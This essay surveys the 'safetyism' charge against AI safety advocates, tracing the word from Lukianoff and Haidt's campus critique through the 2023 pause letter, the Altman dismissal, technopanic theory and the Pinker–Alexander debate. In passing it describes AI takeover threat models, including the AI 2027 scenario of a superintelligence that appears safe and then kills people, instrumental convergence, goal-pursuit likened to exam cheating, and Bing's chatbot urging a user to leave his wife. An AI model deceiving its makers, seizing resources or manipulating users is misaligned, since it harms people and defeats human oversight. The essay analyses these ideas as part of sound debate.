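# The charge that AI safety is "safetyism": its origins, its use in politics, and earlier fights over technology

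## What the charge says and whom it is aimed at

"Safetyism" is a critic's term for treating safety as a supreme value that cannot be traded off against others. Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularised it in a critique of American universities. Since 2023, investors, commentators and politicians have applied it to people who warn that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm and who want governments to restrain it. Those people describe their work as AI safety, meaning research and policy to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Many of their opponents make the same charge without using the word "safetyism".

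### What advocates fear and what they ask for

Advocates (here, people and groups who press for rules or restraint because of severe AI risk) usually begin with two dangers. One is misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which a system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, thinks the size of both dangers depends on human choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he names the safeguards that developers install, the care they take in training, their ability to see what is happening inside a model, and their willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

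Extinction is the extreme case of losing control. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives the reasoning in two steps. First, the goals of a superintelligence, a system more capable than humans in every domain, may diverge from ours (misalignment). Second, whatever its goal, a system gets further towards it by gathering resources and removing obstacles, and people could be both (instrumental convergence). The field calls extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, an existential risk, and its members share personal estimates of the probability, known as "p(doom)". The estimates in New Humanist's account are judgements rather than measurements, and they vary widely. The median expert in a 2023 survey put the chance at 5 per cent over a century if superintelligence arrives. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, says 10 per cent within thirty years without strong regulation.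 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence.

The requests range from disclosure to prohibition. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and allies such as Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Amodei's proposals of November are more detailed. As the Greek trade site InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants public agencies or accredited outsiders to test advanced models, and evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model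 to improve its successors. Under his proposals, the state could block training or release where capabilities had outgrown the safeguards, and a company that obeyed every rule would still be liable in court for the damage it caused.

Licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), was briefly popular in 2023. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that people worried about existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation for months. She co-organised two workshops in August 2023 on how it might work, and came away thinking it was infeasible, at least for the time being.

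These people often disagree with each other. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), whereas Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up as an example to its rivals "woefully inadequate". Online safety and consumer groups have sued five AI companies, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), asking a California judge to stop new models until the companies deal with potentially catastrophic risks.

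Advocates also come from more than one community. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper hostile to the AI safety movement, describes it as a community of researchers with shared methods, a shared commitment to catastrophic risk and overlapping funders. That description fits the core of the movement well but the wider coalition poorly, since the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. A criticism that fits a researcher who has spent ten years on extinction scenarios may not apply at all to a teachers' union.

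### Some terms

Much of the dispute is about what society should do by default before it knows whether a new technology will cause serious harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proven it. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which society allows new technology and regulates it only after harm appears. Precaution risks false alarms, in which people act against a harm that was not coming, while permissionless innovation risks missed warnings, in which they fail to act against one that was.

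Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws. People who agree that Congress should act are divided over preemption, because a weak federal statute could override stronger state ones. ARI and its allies therefore asked for a federal minimum that states may exceed, and Amodei wants the same.

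Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It began with global poverty, but many of its thinkers moved on to existential risk, and its donors pay for a large share of AI safety work. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that formed online and holds that AI should advance as fast as possible. Its members like to call their opponents "doomers", a pejorative for anyone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

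### The charge in four claims

The charge of safetyism amounts to four claims: that fears about AI go beyond the evidence, that safety advocates treat safety as an absolute, that their remedies concentrate control, and that the warnings benefit the people who give them. Critics, meaning people who make any or all of these claims, seldom set them out in order.

Some critics accept that AI could do harm but say that the evidence doesn't justify the alarm. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, has said that runaway superintelligence and mass unemployment are "legitimate things to worry about", but that people have hyped them to a level for which no evidence exists. He is quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and openly partisan piece. The more careful version of the argument examines the steps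 by which a capable machine would lead to catastrophe. In *Against Safetyism*, an essay excerpted by RealClearBooks (2023), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber (2023) doubt several assumptions: that engineers cannot build safety measures into such systems, that nobody can contain them, that natural selection will shape them as it shaped animals, and that a superintelligence will invariably turn evil. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in 2023 by his venture capital firm a16z, Marc Andreessen asks for a testable hypothesis and what would refute it, and complains that the only reply is that he can't prove the disaster won't happen. He also places the fear in a long series of technopanics, or public alarms out of proportion to the harm a technology does, although he concedes that a panic may contain a legitimate concern.

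The complaint about absolutism is that if one possible outcome is the end of humanity, even a minute probability of it seems to outweigh any finite benefit, such as saving a patient who would otherwise die waiting for a drug that AI could have found. Some advocates have written in ways that invite this complaint. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, who must establish that a system is safe when they release it and for as long as it runs. Since complete proof is unlikely in some domains, the paper recommends applying the precautionary principle to existential risks. In a passage from their book *Boom* that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reproduces, Hobart and Huber reply that "AI safetyism" could itself become an existential risk by holding back progress. This is a serious reply, because anyone weighing existential risks should include those that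 caution creates.

Even if the danger is real and advocates weigh it sensibly, somebody would still have to decide which models may exist, and would hold a great deal of power. The Dossier's polemic *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* predicts a permanent class of public and private gatekeepers. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian argument that fear of superintelligence is already making the technology less transparent and more consolidated. Toner, who belongs to the AI safety community, grants part of this. She says people in AI safety circles tend to assume that fewer leading projects, perhaps only one, would be better, and to try to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands.

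The last claim is about motive, or at least interest. Andreessen borrows the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from economists, who took them from American Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted the ban, and the bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, he says, sincere believers give cover to large companies that want the state to protect them from competition, and to professionals whose salaries depend on alarm. Sacks has a more concrete version, which Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports. He argues that complying with Amodei's proposals would have a fixed cost, which a giant with a single family of models could absorb but the makers of many small custom models could not. Scott Alexander, who thinks all the versions are false, lists two that other people tell in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026): that companies talk up the danger to advertise the power of their product,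 and that talk of extinction distracts the public from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use.

Each of the four claims can be true or false regardless of the others, and critics do hold some without the rest. The commentator Dave Karpf doubts the insiders' predictions of doom but wants regulation. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that the insiders mean what they say, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. A week later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to letting the industry regulate itself and argued that regulation shapes what a technology becomes. Toner takes the risks seriously but finds some of the remedies too controlling. She also rejects the picture of a community that cannot bear risk, because the people she knows think in expected values and like long-shot bets with huge potential gains. The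 Dossier accuses advocates of a grab for control but allows that most of them are sincere. Andreessen says that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right, so his argument about capture does not depend on his argument about evidence.

None of the four claims alone shows that a particular law is bad. A statute might require developers to test their models and publish the results. Even if the fear of extinction is baseless, the tests may catch a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, takes roughly this line. It questions estimates of doom and sees little evidence of machines with wills of their own, but it calls on governments to deal with software that can do terrible damage without having a will. Even if the statute's loudest supporter cares only about safety, the legislature that amended it may have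 considered many other things. Whether the statute concentrates control depends on its terms, since a duty to publish does not give anyone a licensing board's power to refuse. If a large company stands to gain, that is a good reason to estimate what compliance would cost a small one. Refuting all four claims would not show that any bill was worth passing, either.

### The camps

Technology investors such as Andreessen and Sacks want AI to advance quickly under light rules, and the Trump administration largely agrees, not least because both fear that China will take the lead. Libertarian policy analysts object on principle to making inventors ask permission. The best-known academic sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who, in the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, regard AI as a "normal" technology on the scale of electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian visions. Critics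 on the left also reject the talk of extinction, but they want more regulation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but that extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI. Others on this side, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, put bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers first. The advocates include scientists like Hinton, the funders and researchers around effective altruism, and, more recently, some right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon, who appeared with Sanders at a conference in Washington to demand restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other laboratories that build frontier models don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They issue some of the gravest warnings about the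 technology they sell, so critics suspect them of wanting a cartel, and ARI and its allies tell the Senate not to trust them to set the rules.

Some people have begun to use the label without meaning it as an insult. When a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a national argument in September 2026, Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, included "safetyists" as an ordinary name for one of them and gave Hinton as an example.

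## How the word passed from American campuses to AI

### The campus meaning

For most of his career Greg Lukianoff, a lawyer who defends free speech at American universities, had seen calls for censorship come from administrators. Around 2013 he noticed students making them. They wanted professors to drop upsetting texts and universities to cancel speakers, and they gave reasons that sounded medical, saying the material would "trigger" them or make them feel unsafe. In May 2014 he took this to Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. They wrote an article for The Atlantic in 2015, in which they called the pattern "vindictive protectiveness". As the trend spread to other countries, they wrote a book with the same title as the article, The Coddling of the American Mind (2018), and they recount this history in its *Introduction*. Pamela Paresky, who joined the book project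 as Lukianoff's chief research officer, came up with the word "safetyism", and they credit her in the book's *Acknowledgements*.

In *The Untruth of Fragility*, the book's first chapter, Lukianoff and Haidt (2018) define safetyism as a culture or belief system in which safety has become a sacred value and people refuse to trade it off against other concerns, "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". They consider protecting others a virtue that becomes a vice when taken to extremes.

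Lukianoff and Haidt blame three "great untruths": that what doesn't kill you makes you weaker, that you should always trust your feelings, and that life is a battle between good people and evil people. To count as one, an idea must contradict both ancient wisdom and modern research on well-being, and harm those who embrace it. Safetyism belongs mainly with the first, the belief that people are fragile. They counter that belief with an idea from the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. A teacup is fragile and a plastic cup is resilient, but a muscle or an immune system is "antifragile", meaning it needs stress to develop. They say children are antifragile too.

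Lukianoff and Haidt's main example is peanut allergy, which more than tripled among young American children between the mid-1990s and 2008, while parents and schools were keeping peanuts away from them. In a trial published in 2015, researchers recruited the parents of 640 infants at high risk of the allergy. They told half the parents to avoid peanuts and the other half to feed their babies a peanut snack at least three times a week. By the age of five, 17 per cent of the children in the first group had the allergy, against 3 per cent in the second. Lukianoff and Haidt suspect a similar loop in children's psychological development, in which protection makes children more fragile and adults respond to the fragility by protecting them more.

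They also say that the meaning of "safety" widened. In the twentieth century it usually meant physical safety. By 2014 Oberlin College was urging its faculty to show that they cared about students' "safety" by giving trigger warnings, which alert a class to distressing material. At Brown University, students who objected to a debate about rape culture set up a room with cookies, colouring books and a video of puppies for anyone it upset. The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam called this kind of widening "concept creep". In a 2016 article he traced how words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" had come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. In 1980 the American manual of psychiatry limited post-traumatic stress disorder to the effects of events, such as war, rape and torture, that would distress almost anyone. By the early 2000s some therapists applied "trauma" to anything that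 a person had experienced as harmful and that had lasting ill effects, and the person's own report had largely replaced an outside standard.

### Criticism of the book

The peanut trial is good evidence about peanuts, but the chapter contains no comparable experiment on trigger warnings or safe spaces. For their claims about the mind, Lukianoff and Haidt rely on research in which most people report having grown after a trauma, and on therapists who gradually expose patients to what frightens them, under supervision. Both support the general idea that avoidance can be harmful, but neither shows that warning a class about Ovid makes anyone more fragile. A 2022 study by Jared Celniker and colleagues came closer. It found that students with more distorted habits of thought were also more likely to hold safetyist beliefs and to favour trigger warnings, though this correlation does not show which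 causes which.

Many professors doubted that there was much of a trend to explain. Haidt recalls in Times Higher Education's *The fragile generation and the coddling of young minds* that they accused him and Lukianoff of cherry-picking five or ten well-known anecdotes. Others thought the pair had mistaken justified anger for a disorder. Salon's *Campus PC panic is getting ridiculous* (2015) responded to the original article's complaint about "catastrophizing" by arguing that the scarcity of black and Latino students at elite universities really was a catastrophe, though its writer admitted that the campus left had sometimes punished people far too harshly. Reviewing the book in the Guardian, Moira Weigel accused the pair of telling young people, from a position of comfort, that their problems were all in their heads. That is unfair to the text, because Lukianoff and Haidt explicitly deny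 this and say only that habits of thought affect how people cope with real problems. A review for NACADA (2018), an association of academic advisers, makes the better objection that they neglect research on links between distressing speech and physical harm. If those links are strong, the line between emotional and physical safety is less clear than the book's argument requires.

In 2014, Lukianoff and Haidt suspected that universities were teaching students to think in anxious ways. By 2017, they had concluded that colleges were responding to a national wave of adolescent anxiety and depression and had not been its main cause, according to Sean Stevens's (2018) summary of *The Coddling of the American Mind*. Haidt has since campaigned against phones and social media, which he blames for that wave.

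### From lockdowns to everything else

Lukianoff and Haidt themselves applied the word beyond the campus. In *Wiser Organizations*, on their website for *The Coddling of the American Mind*, they say that safetyism has been taking root in companies and other organisations since 2018.

During the pandemic, opponents of lockdowns and school closures began to use the word, and its meaning shifted. The virus could kill people, so nobody could accuse those who feared it of confusing discomfort with danger. Only the original definition's complaint about trade-offs survived, now between limiting infections and protecting schooling, income and liberty. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a Substack essay, lists lockdowns, school closures, mandates and censorship under "safetyism" and says that they left the world less healthy and less safe. When Lukianoff and Haidt put their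 chapter online during the crisis, they said only that its ideas might help people grow through the hardship.

The word "safetyism" has itself undergone some concept creep. *Safetyism in a perilous world* (2026), a column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, describes its use in complaints about padded playgrounds and school crossing guards, by critics who seem to regard any attention to safety as an overreaction. The column also applies the word to conservatives, calling the removal of books with "divisive concepts" from schools another sort of safetyism.

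### The spring of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists wrote first about copyright and student cheating. According to *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, the turning point came with the release of Microsoft's new Bing, whose chatbot produced messages declaring love for a New York Times columnist and urging him to leave his wife. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They should use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, the letter said, and governments should force them to stop if they refused. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The letter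 also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in Time, he forecast that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and so demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that states should track sales of the specialised chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war, because a nuclear war would leave survivors.

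Critics have quoted the passage about airstrikes ever since. A reader commenting on Human Progress thinks it should have ended Yudkowsky's career and complains that respectable people absorbed it instead. The reader grants that AI could be dangerous, as nuclear weapons and biotechnology are, but asks whether the mere possibility of catastrophe can justify halting progress.

On 17 April, less than three weeks after the Time article, the technology newsletter Pirate Wires published "Against Safetyism" by Hobart and Huber (2023). Hobart writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Huber is a writer and the founder of a technology company. Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, wrote in a preface that he was no blind accelerationist and that concern about AI was generally justified. But he dismissed complaints about "racist computers" and chatbots that break up marriages, and he rejected "firebombing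 data centers", a loose description of what Yudkowsky had proposed. He wrote that the philosophy of safetyism was perhaps more dangerous than any of the field's existential worries.

The essay, as excerpted by RealClearBooks, opens with Musk's remark that AI researchers are "summoning the demon" and then describes two thought experiments. One is Roko's basilisk, a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. The other is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. Hobart and Huber object that such stories often treat machines as if they were human. The objection applies to the basilisk, which behaves like a vengeful god, but it applies much less to the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous to show how a machine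 could kill people without malice. Hobart and Huber use the word "evil" for what a superintelligence supposedly must become, but the word does not describe the paperclip maximizer.

Hobart and Huber make the rest of their case in *Boom*, their 2024 book on technological stagnation. In the passage that Cafe Hayek reproduces, they warn that AI safetyism could itself become an existential risk because it dominates Silicon Valley. They group it with the reaction against nuclear power, the backlash against fracking, and the view that exploring space is an escape from problems on Earth. Safetyism has by now come to mean resistance to new technology in general, and they call it a danger to civilisation. Their argument has three steps: predictions of catastrophe rest on doubtful assumptions, obsession with catastrophe holds back AI, and a society that holds back its technologies puts its own future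 at risk.

Each step needs more support than these passages give it. Safetyism was hardly dominant in 2023, when no leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company by July. On the usual definition, stagnation would be an existential risk only if it were permanent or left people helpless against something else that could destroy them. A few lost years would do harm but wouldn't meet that definition. Not everyone who shares the pair's enthusiasm for progress accepts the opposition, either. Replying to a reader on the newsletter Roots of Progress, its writer declined to be counted on the "safetyist" side, called the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism a false dichotomy, and praised the engineers who gave nuclear plants their containment structures.

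Marc Andreessen, who had argued in a June essay that AI would save the world, widened the attack in October with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He described a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology, under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was a form of murder. This is the charge of safetyism in different words. The manifesto draws attention to the people caution could harm, which the pause letter did not do. But Andreessen did not estimate how many people that would be, and treating every delay as murder rules out trade-offs as firmly as safetyism does.

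### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days. Without more details from the board, many people attributed the dismissal to effective altruism, a movement whose reputation had collapsed a year earlier with the fortune of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Three of the board's six members, including Altman, worked for the company. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that two of the three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement.

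Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". In Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter, Roberts (2023) quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was really an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" means someone who wants to slow technology down), the board had burned $80 billion of value. Solana, in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, wrote of a cult and said that more than 700 of the 770 employees had threatened to leave. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* said that nothing in the affair made sense without the directors' belief that superintelligence might wipe out humanity. None of these passages contains the word "safetyism". *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* does use it, and places the board's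 "coup" at the end of a series that runs from climate policy through lockdowns to the control of computer chips.

When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote on Twitter that the decision to fire Sam Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow OpenAI's work. She later told the Wall Street Journal that the problem was a lack of trust rather than AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. During the crisis, she had also said that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with the board's mission, a remark her critics could fairly hold against her. In the same interview, she explained it as a response to intimidation by a company lawyer.

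The directors who replaced the old board had no reason to protect Toner, but they agree with her that safety concerns did not drive the decision to remove Altman. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, complained that she kept returning to the subject. But he also said that an outside law firm's review had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. He and a fellow director, Larry Summers, repeated in The Economist that the review had rejected a safety motive, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives a more ordinary account, in which directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, and two senior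 colleagues, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, joined Toner in documenting his conduct.

Safety did play some part in the board's dispute with Altman. Quartz reports Toner's claims that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had tried to remove her after she published a paper critical of its safety practices. If they are true, the board had a grievance about safety, but that does not show it wanted to stop the work, which is what the talk of a coup implied. Such talk is familiar to safety advocates. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* complains that people who warn of existential risk are often told they belong to a cult, usually in place of an argument.

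### How well the campus argument fits AI

The complaint about sacred values applies easily to AI, since Lukianoff and Haidt's definition fits anyone who would accept no risk from AI, whatever the benefits. The complaint that protection backfires applies less well. Children who avoid peanuts lose an exposure that their bodies need, and so become vulnerable to peanuts. In *Boom*, people who avoid AI lose its benefits, which is a real loss but doesn't make them more vulnerable to AI. A closer parallel would be a safeguard that made AI itself more dangerous. A few philosophers argue that safety measures could do this by preventing small failures, which would let systems become more powerful before a large one.

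The idea of concept creep hardly applies to AI. Lukianoff and Haidt objected to people who described hurt feelings as danger, whereas an engineered pathogen would be a physical danger, and Yudkowsky was writing about the death of everyone. Some of what companies do in the name of safety, such as training a chatbot not to offend, is closer to the campus case, and Solana had that in mind when he mocked the worry about racist computers.

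On physical safety, Lukianoff and Haidt are friendlier to advocates than those who borrow from their book are. They call making America physically safer for children a great triumph of the late twentieth century, although they suspect that it went too far in places. They credit lawsuits, investigative journalists and consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader, who attacked the car industry, and they note that all fifty states made child car seats compulsory between 1978 and 1985. An advocate who wants independent audits of AI models could claim Nader as a predecessor. Such audits would also differ from the overprotection that Lukianoff and Haidt condemn, because a government that makes a company test its model is protecting other people, while a parent who keeps a child off a climbing frame does it for the child's own good and may stunt the child.

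Critics also borrow the book's psychology when they treat fear of AI as a symptom. Catastrophizing, in Stevens's summary, means fixing on the worst outcome and seeing it as the most likely one. Yudkowsky's forecast fits that description, but it is a distortion only if he is wrong, which psychology can't settle. People who give lower numbers, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 per cent or the median expert's 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, aren't catastrophizing in this sense, because they think catastrophe is unlikely but the chance of it is still too high.

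The largest difference concerns losses that nobody can undo. According to a set of 2019 reading notes on his book *Antifragile*, Taleb wants systems to welcome shocks only when the largest possible loss is small, because a real chance of losing everything is usually not worth taking even for a large gain. Childhood mostly meets this condition, since children recover from scraped knees and failed exams. Many of the harms that AI can cause meet it too. Banks and hospitals can repair their defences after a wave of fraud or a bad cyberattack, and a society that had never experienced either would be less prepared when one came. But nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so critics can't answer that fear by appealing to antifragility and have to show that it is unfounded.

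## The claim that fear outruns the evidence

Critics who say that fear of AI exceeds the evidence usually also explain why people are afraid. They take the explanation from research on public alarm, which was first prompted by fights between teenagers at an English seaside resort.

### The theory of panics

At Easter 1964, groups of Mods and Rockers scuffled in Clacton, broke some windows and wrecked some beach huts. National newspapers described a day of terror. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied what followed in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Reporters exaggerated the damage and predicted more of it, until people saw a scooter or a style of dress as a sign of trouble. Editors and politicians demanded action, police and magistrates grew harsher, and the attention led to more of the trouble it was supposed to stop. Cohen later insisted that a moral panic can be about something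 that really happened. The term means that people exaggerated how serious it was, either in itself or compared with worse problems they were ignoring.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours permissionless innovation, applied the idea to technology in a 2013 law review article. He added "threat inflation", a term from the study of war for attempts by elites to raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would support. He argued that technopanics recur because older people idealise the world they grew up in, bad news sells, some groups gain from alarm, and people assume that media harm others more than themselves. He worried most about the laws that follow, since frightened legislators may ban things that society would have learned to live with.

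The psychologist Amy Orben explained the repetition differently in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One of her examples is a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In Orben's cycle, a new technology spreads, parents worry, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory carried over from the last technology. Before they have good results, something newer arrives and the cycle restarts. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* points to three prominent critics of social media who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. But Orben complains that research is too slow to help anyone make good policy, not that the worries are baseless. And in her cases, unlike with extinction, researchers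 can compare heavy users with light ones and eventually get an answer.

Thierer returned to the subject with Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which the Abundance Institute published in May 2024. They grant that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue soberly. They object when writers invoke godlike powers and end times, rely on films such as The Terminator, demand sweeping controls that may extend to military force, and ignore the downsides of those controls. Yudkowsky's article in Time fits at least part of that description. But their examples of extreme rhetoric include a quotation from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that a superintelligence would probably wipe people out because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it had turned evil. Tegmark was explaining how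 a superintelligence would cause harm, and calling his explanation rhetoric doesn't address whether it is correct.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares belief in technological doom with the Christian movements that expected the end of the world in earlier centuries. It finds very similar psychological effects on believers, though it considers the match loose. An essay for the Social Science Research Council concludes that today's prophecies are no different from the old ones, and so matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because people had also been predicting the end of the world for centuries when physicists built the hydrogen bomb, and those predictions had no bearing on what the bomb could do.

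All these accounts describe how frightened people behave, which is much the same whether or not the danger is real. To show that a fear is a panic, a critic needs evidence about the danger itself. The critic's case would be stronger if nobody could describe a plausible way for the harm to happen, if the harm failed to appear where people had predicted it, or if those people kept demanding the same measures whatever happened.

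### Pinker and Alexander on how it would happen

There is little doubt about how people could misuse AI, but loss of control is harder to picture. Two well-known writers argued about it in public in the autumn of 2026. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had been sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had co-written "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence that appears to be safe cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

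Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate in September. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered his arguments on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

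Pinker and Alexander disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks the scenarios treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and its knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. Alexander says he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress must stop just short of human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together in people, in other animals and in AI models, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. He also notes that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would get over their failures at simple problems, such as counting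 trophies on a table, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially.

Alexander is plainly right about the forecasts. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of Pinker's September letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. But his point about knowledge still holds. A machine that designs a virus still has to test it, and experiments take time, equipment and usually people. How much protection that gives depends on how quickly such a machine could get the experiments done, and we can't settle that by defining intelligence.

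Even a very intelligent machine might not be powerful. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that physicists do not run the world, and that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. One of his readers answers that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what it has learned. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. His argument therefore weakens the case that a single brilliant AI could take over more than the case that people could lose control.

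Pinker also argues that the scenarios rest on a confusion between intelligence and a drive to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* he traces that drive in humans to the competitive process of natural selection, and sees no reason why a machine designed by engineers should acquire it. Under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an Alignment Forum post about an earlier exchange, readers made the usual reply that he had missed instrumental convergence, the idea that resources are useful for almost any goal. Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that this requires only competence aimed at a goal, not consciousness or a desire for domination. That answers Pinker's objection, but instrumental convergence is a deduction about systems that pursue a goal consistently over a long period. It can't establish that training produces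 such systems, which requires examining the systems that exist.

Pinker also thinks the paperclip maximizer is odd because it has only one goal. In *Enlightenment Now*, he finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to take over the planet yet too stupid to see that a request for paperclips has limits. Present-day chatbots partly support his view, because they usually grasp what a request implies. But a system may understand what its makers meant and still pursue whatever its training led it to pursue, just as a student may know what an exam is meant to measure and still cheat.

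They also argue about numbers. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Pinker complains that believers start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. Each added step does lower the probability. If a catastrophe needs five things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is 17 per cent. But 17 per cent would still be alarming, and more than one chain of events might lead to the same end. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and elsewhere at one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's verdict on such estimates: "moods with decimal points". An estimate that varies this much between essays is not a measurement, although Alexander may have good reasons to think that the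 chance isn't tiny.

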